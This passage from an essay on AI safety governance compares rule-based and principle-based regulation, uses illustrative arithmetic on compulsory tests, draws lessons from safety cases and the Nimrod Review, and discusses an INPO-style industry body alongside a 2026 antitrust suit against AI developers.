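Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their analogy is limited because AI companies discuss their possible failures far more openly than the NRC or Boeing did. They add that safety talk is part of some companies' commercial identity. But Stephen Hanauer's memoranda show that an organization can do little about its weaknesses even when some of its people understand them very well.

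### Fixed requirements or discretion

If passing tests breeds complacency, one remedy is to stop prescribing tests and require developers to meet broad principles instead. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches before most of today's AI laws existed. A rule sets a speed limit of 70 miles per hour, while a principle requires drivers to go at a reasonable speed. For AI, a rule might require a developer to test for dangerous capabilities using a set protocol, while a principle might require only that the system be safe and secure.

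Rules tell companies what is required of them and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Schuett and colleagues use US nuclear regulation as an example of the rule-based approach, although the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since moved towards principles. For AI, they recommend relying mostly on principles at first, having regulators and outside experts closely monitor how developers apply them, and adding rules as knowledge improves.

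This advice assumes, among other things, that AI risks are poorly understood and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Both assumptions still look reasonable. But the advice also depends on close oversight, without which principles leave the public relying on the company's judgment. Governments have been quicker to give companies discretion than to supervise how they use it. The EU's AI Office has only a small staff to review developers' justifications, and the American state laws mostly hold a company to its own standard.

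The case for fixed requirements is strongest when someone is in a hurry. An executive with a release date can always argue that the monitoring is good enough, but it is much harder to argue with a rule that nobody may start a cybersecurity test until someone has tried, and failed, to reach an outside address from inside the test environment. The rule is narrow and dull, and a determined person could record the check as done without doing it, but it would have caught the open connection in Anthropic's tests and probably prevented several break-ins.

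Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that a reviewer can't easily tell whether a company has kept a vague commitment of its own. They describe turning such commitments into controls that a reviewer can mark yes or no, which they expect staff would also find easier to follow. In one of their invented examples, a company names two people to monitor a safety case. But a company could pass this control by naming two people who never have time to look at the safety case.

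Simple arithmetic helps show when compulsory tests would do more harm than good. Suppose the tests cover 40 per cent of a model's serious flaws and catch 60 per cent of those, or 24 per cent of the total. Before the tests, a careless company found 10 per cent of all serious flaws by its own methods, and a careful one found 50 per cent. Assume that both companies now rely on the tests alone for the flaws the tests cover.

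| Company | Flaws found before | Found after, if staff search as well as before elsewhere | Found after, if staff stop searching elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 10% | 30% | 24% |
| Careful | 50% | 54% | 24% |

The careless company improves even if its staff do nothing beyond the tests. The careful company gains at most four percentage points, and it is worse off if its success rate on the remaining flaws falls from 50 per cent to below about 43 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is similar to what Alfred Marcus found at nuclear plants, where autonomy was associated with good results mainly at plants that had already been well run.

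Fixed tests are therefore easiest to justify at companies that would otherwise do little safety work, and most dangerous when they take up the time of people who were good at finding problems on their own. A regulator that can't tell which kind of company it is dealing with should probably require both the tests and some open-ended searching for problems, as the EU code does.

### Safety cases and the Nimrod Review

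A safety case would directly address Stein-Perlman's complaint, because the developer has to explain why its test results mean that the model is safe. Buhl and colleagues proposed the method for advanced AI in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby drew on their experience with systems such as aircraft flight controls to examine how the same engineering methods could support AI safety frameworks. One of their main questions is what "the system" is, which would have been worth asking about a test network that turned out to include the internet.

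The Nimrod Review is a warning against expecting too much of safety cases. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had probably caught fire on a hot duct in the aircraft, a danger that a competent safety case should have found. BAE Systems, which prepared most of the safety case, had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and about 30 per cent "unclassified". The military team responsible for the aircraft accepted the work anyway, and the outside adviser didn't stop it.

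The Nimrod safety case is closer to the pattern the Kemeny Commission found than anything yet known about AI. People relied on the document's existence more than on its contents, and the accident came from a hazard it had not dealt with. But the complacency came before the safety case. People assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for about thirty years, and that assumption turned the safety case into paperwork.

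If AI developers are similar, changing how they demonstrate safety won't help much. A team that is already sure its model is fine, or has announced a release date, can write a long, well-organized argument as carelessly as it can complete a checklist. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them short and easy to understand, have the people who run the system write them, and rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start from the conclusion.

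Companies could also appoint someone to attack the argument. Kroll and colleagues note that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend scepticism at every stage as a defence against complacency. But Kroll and colleagues also cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect when the rest of the group saw the dissent as a formality. A critic needs access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision.

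A useful sign that a safety case is more than paperwork is that it has delayed a release or changed a product. Developers could publish how often that happens without revealing anything sensitive. If a long series of safety cases has never changed a decision, regulators should be worried, even if each case was convincing.

### An industry body and the antitrust suit

The Commission also recommended that the industry police itself, which led to INPO. Brundage and colleagues propose something partly similar for AI. Independent auditors would examine a whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. This would fill a gap, since current assessments rarely look at safety culture. Another body would supervise the auditors, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for American accountants, partly because Brundage and colleagues worry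 that the audits could themselves become a "checkbox exercise".

These auditors would be outside professionals. A closer copy of INPO would borrow engineers from Google and OpenAI to spend two weeks watching people work at Anthropic. They would know where to look, and they might notice when an explanation made no sense. OpenAI and Anthropic have set a small precedent by assessing the safety of each other's models.

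AI clearly meets one of the conditions that helped INPO succeed, because it has a small number of leading companies. These companies also share some risk, if CNAS is right that a single disaster could damage trust in the whole technology. But customers who leave one AI company after an accident can easily switch to another, so the accident might even help its rivals. AI developers have no regulator that licenses each model and no mutual insurer that sets premiums by safety grade. Some insurers exclude harm from AI altogether, according to Brundage and colleagues.

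Competition further weakens the comparison. In 1979 most American utilities had a monopoly in their own area, so they lost nothing by teaching each other how to run a reactor. The leading AI companies sell similar products to the same customers, and cooperation between them can break the law.

On 18 September 2026 four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Six days earlier Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI progress for the sake of safety, and leaders of the other three companies had publicly agreed. Huamani reported that the plaintiffs consider this an illegal agreement that made their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to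 AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

Safety may not be much of a defence for an agreement of this kind. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The engineers said that price competition would lead to dangerous structures, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable. The plaintiffs may well lose anyway, because public statements of agreement are not necessarily a binding deal.

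An AI version of INPO could probably share testing methods and accident reports without much legal trouble, because better tests don't reduce what anyone can buy. Acting on a serious problem would be harder. If a body run by rival AI companies told one of them to delay a model, or to change its leadership as INPO did over Peach Bottom, both the company and a court could reasonably suspect the competitors' motives.

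Amodei anticipated the problem and asked the US government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least allow them through a narrow antitrust waiver. The industry body could instead pass its findings to a regulator, which would decide whether to delay the model. That would be safer legally, but it requires a regulator with the power and staff to act, as INPO had in the NRC.
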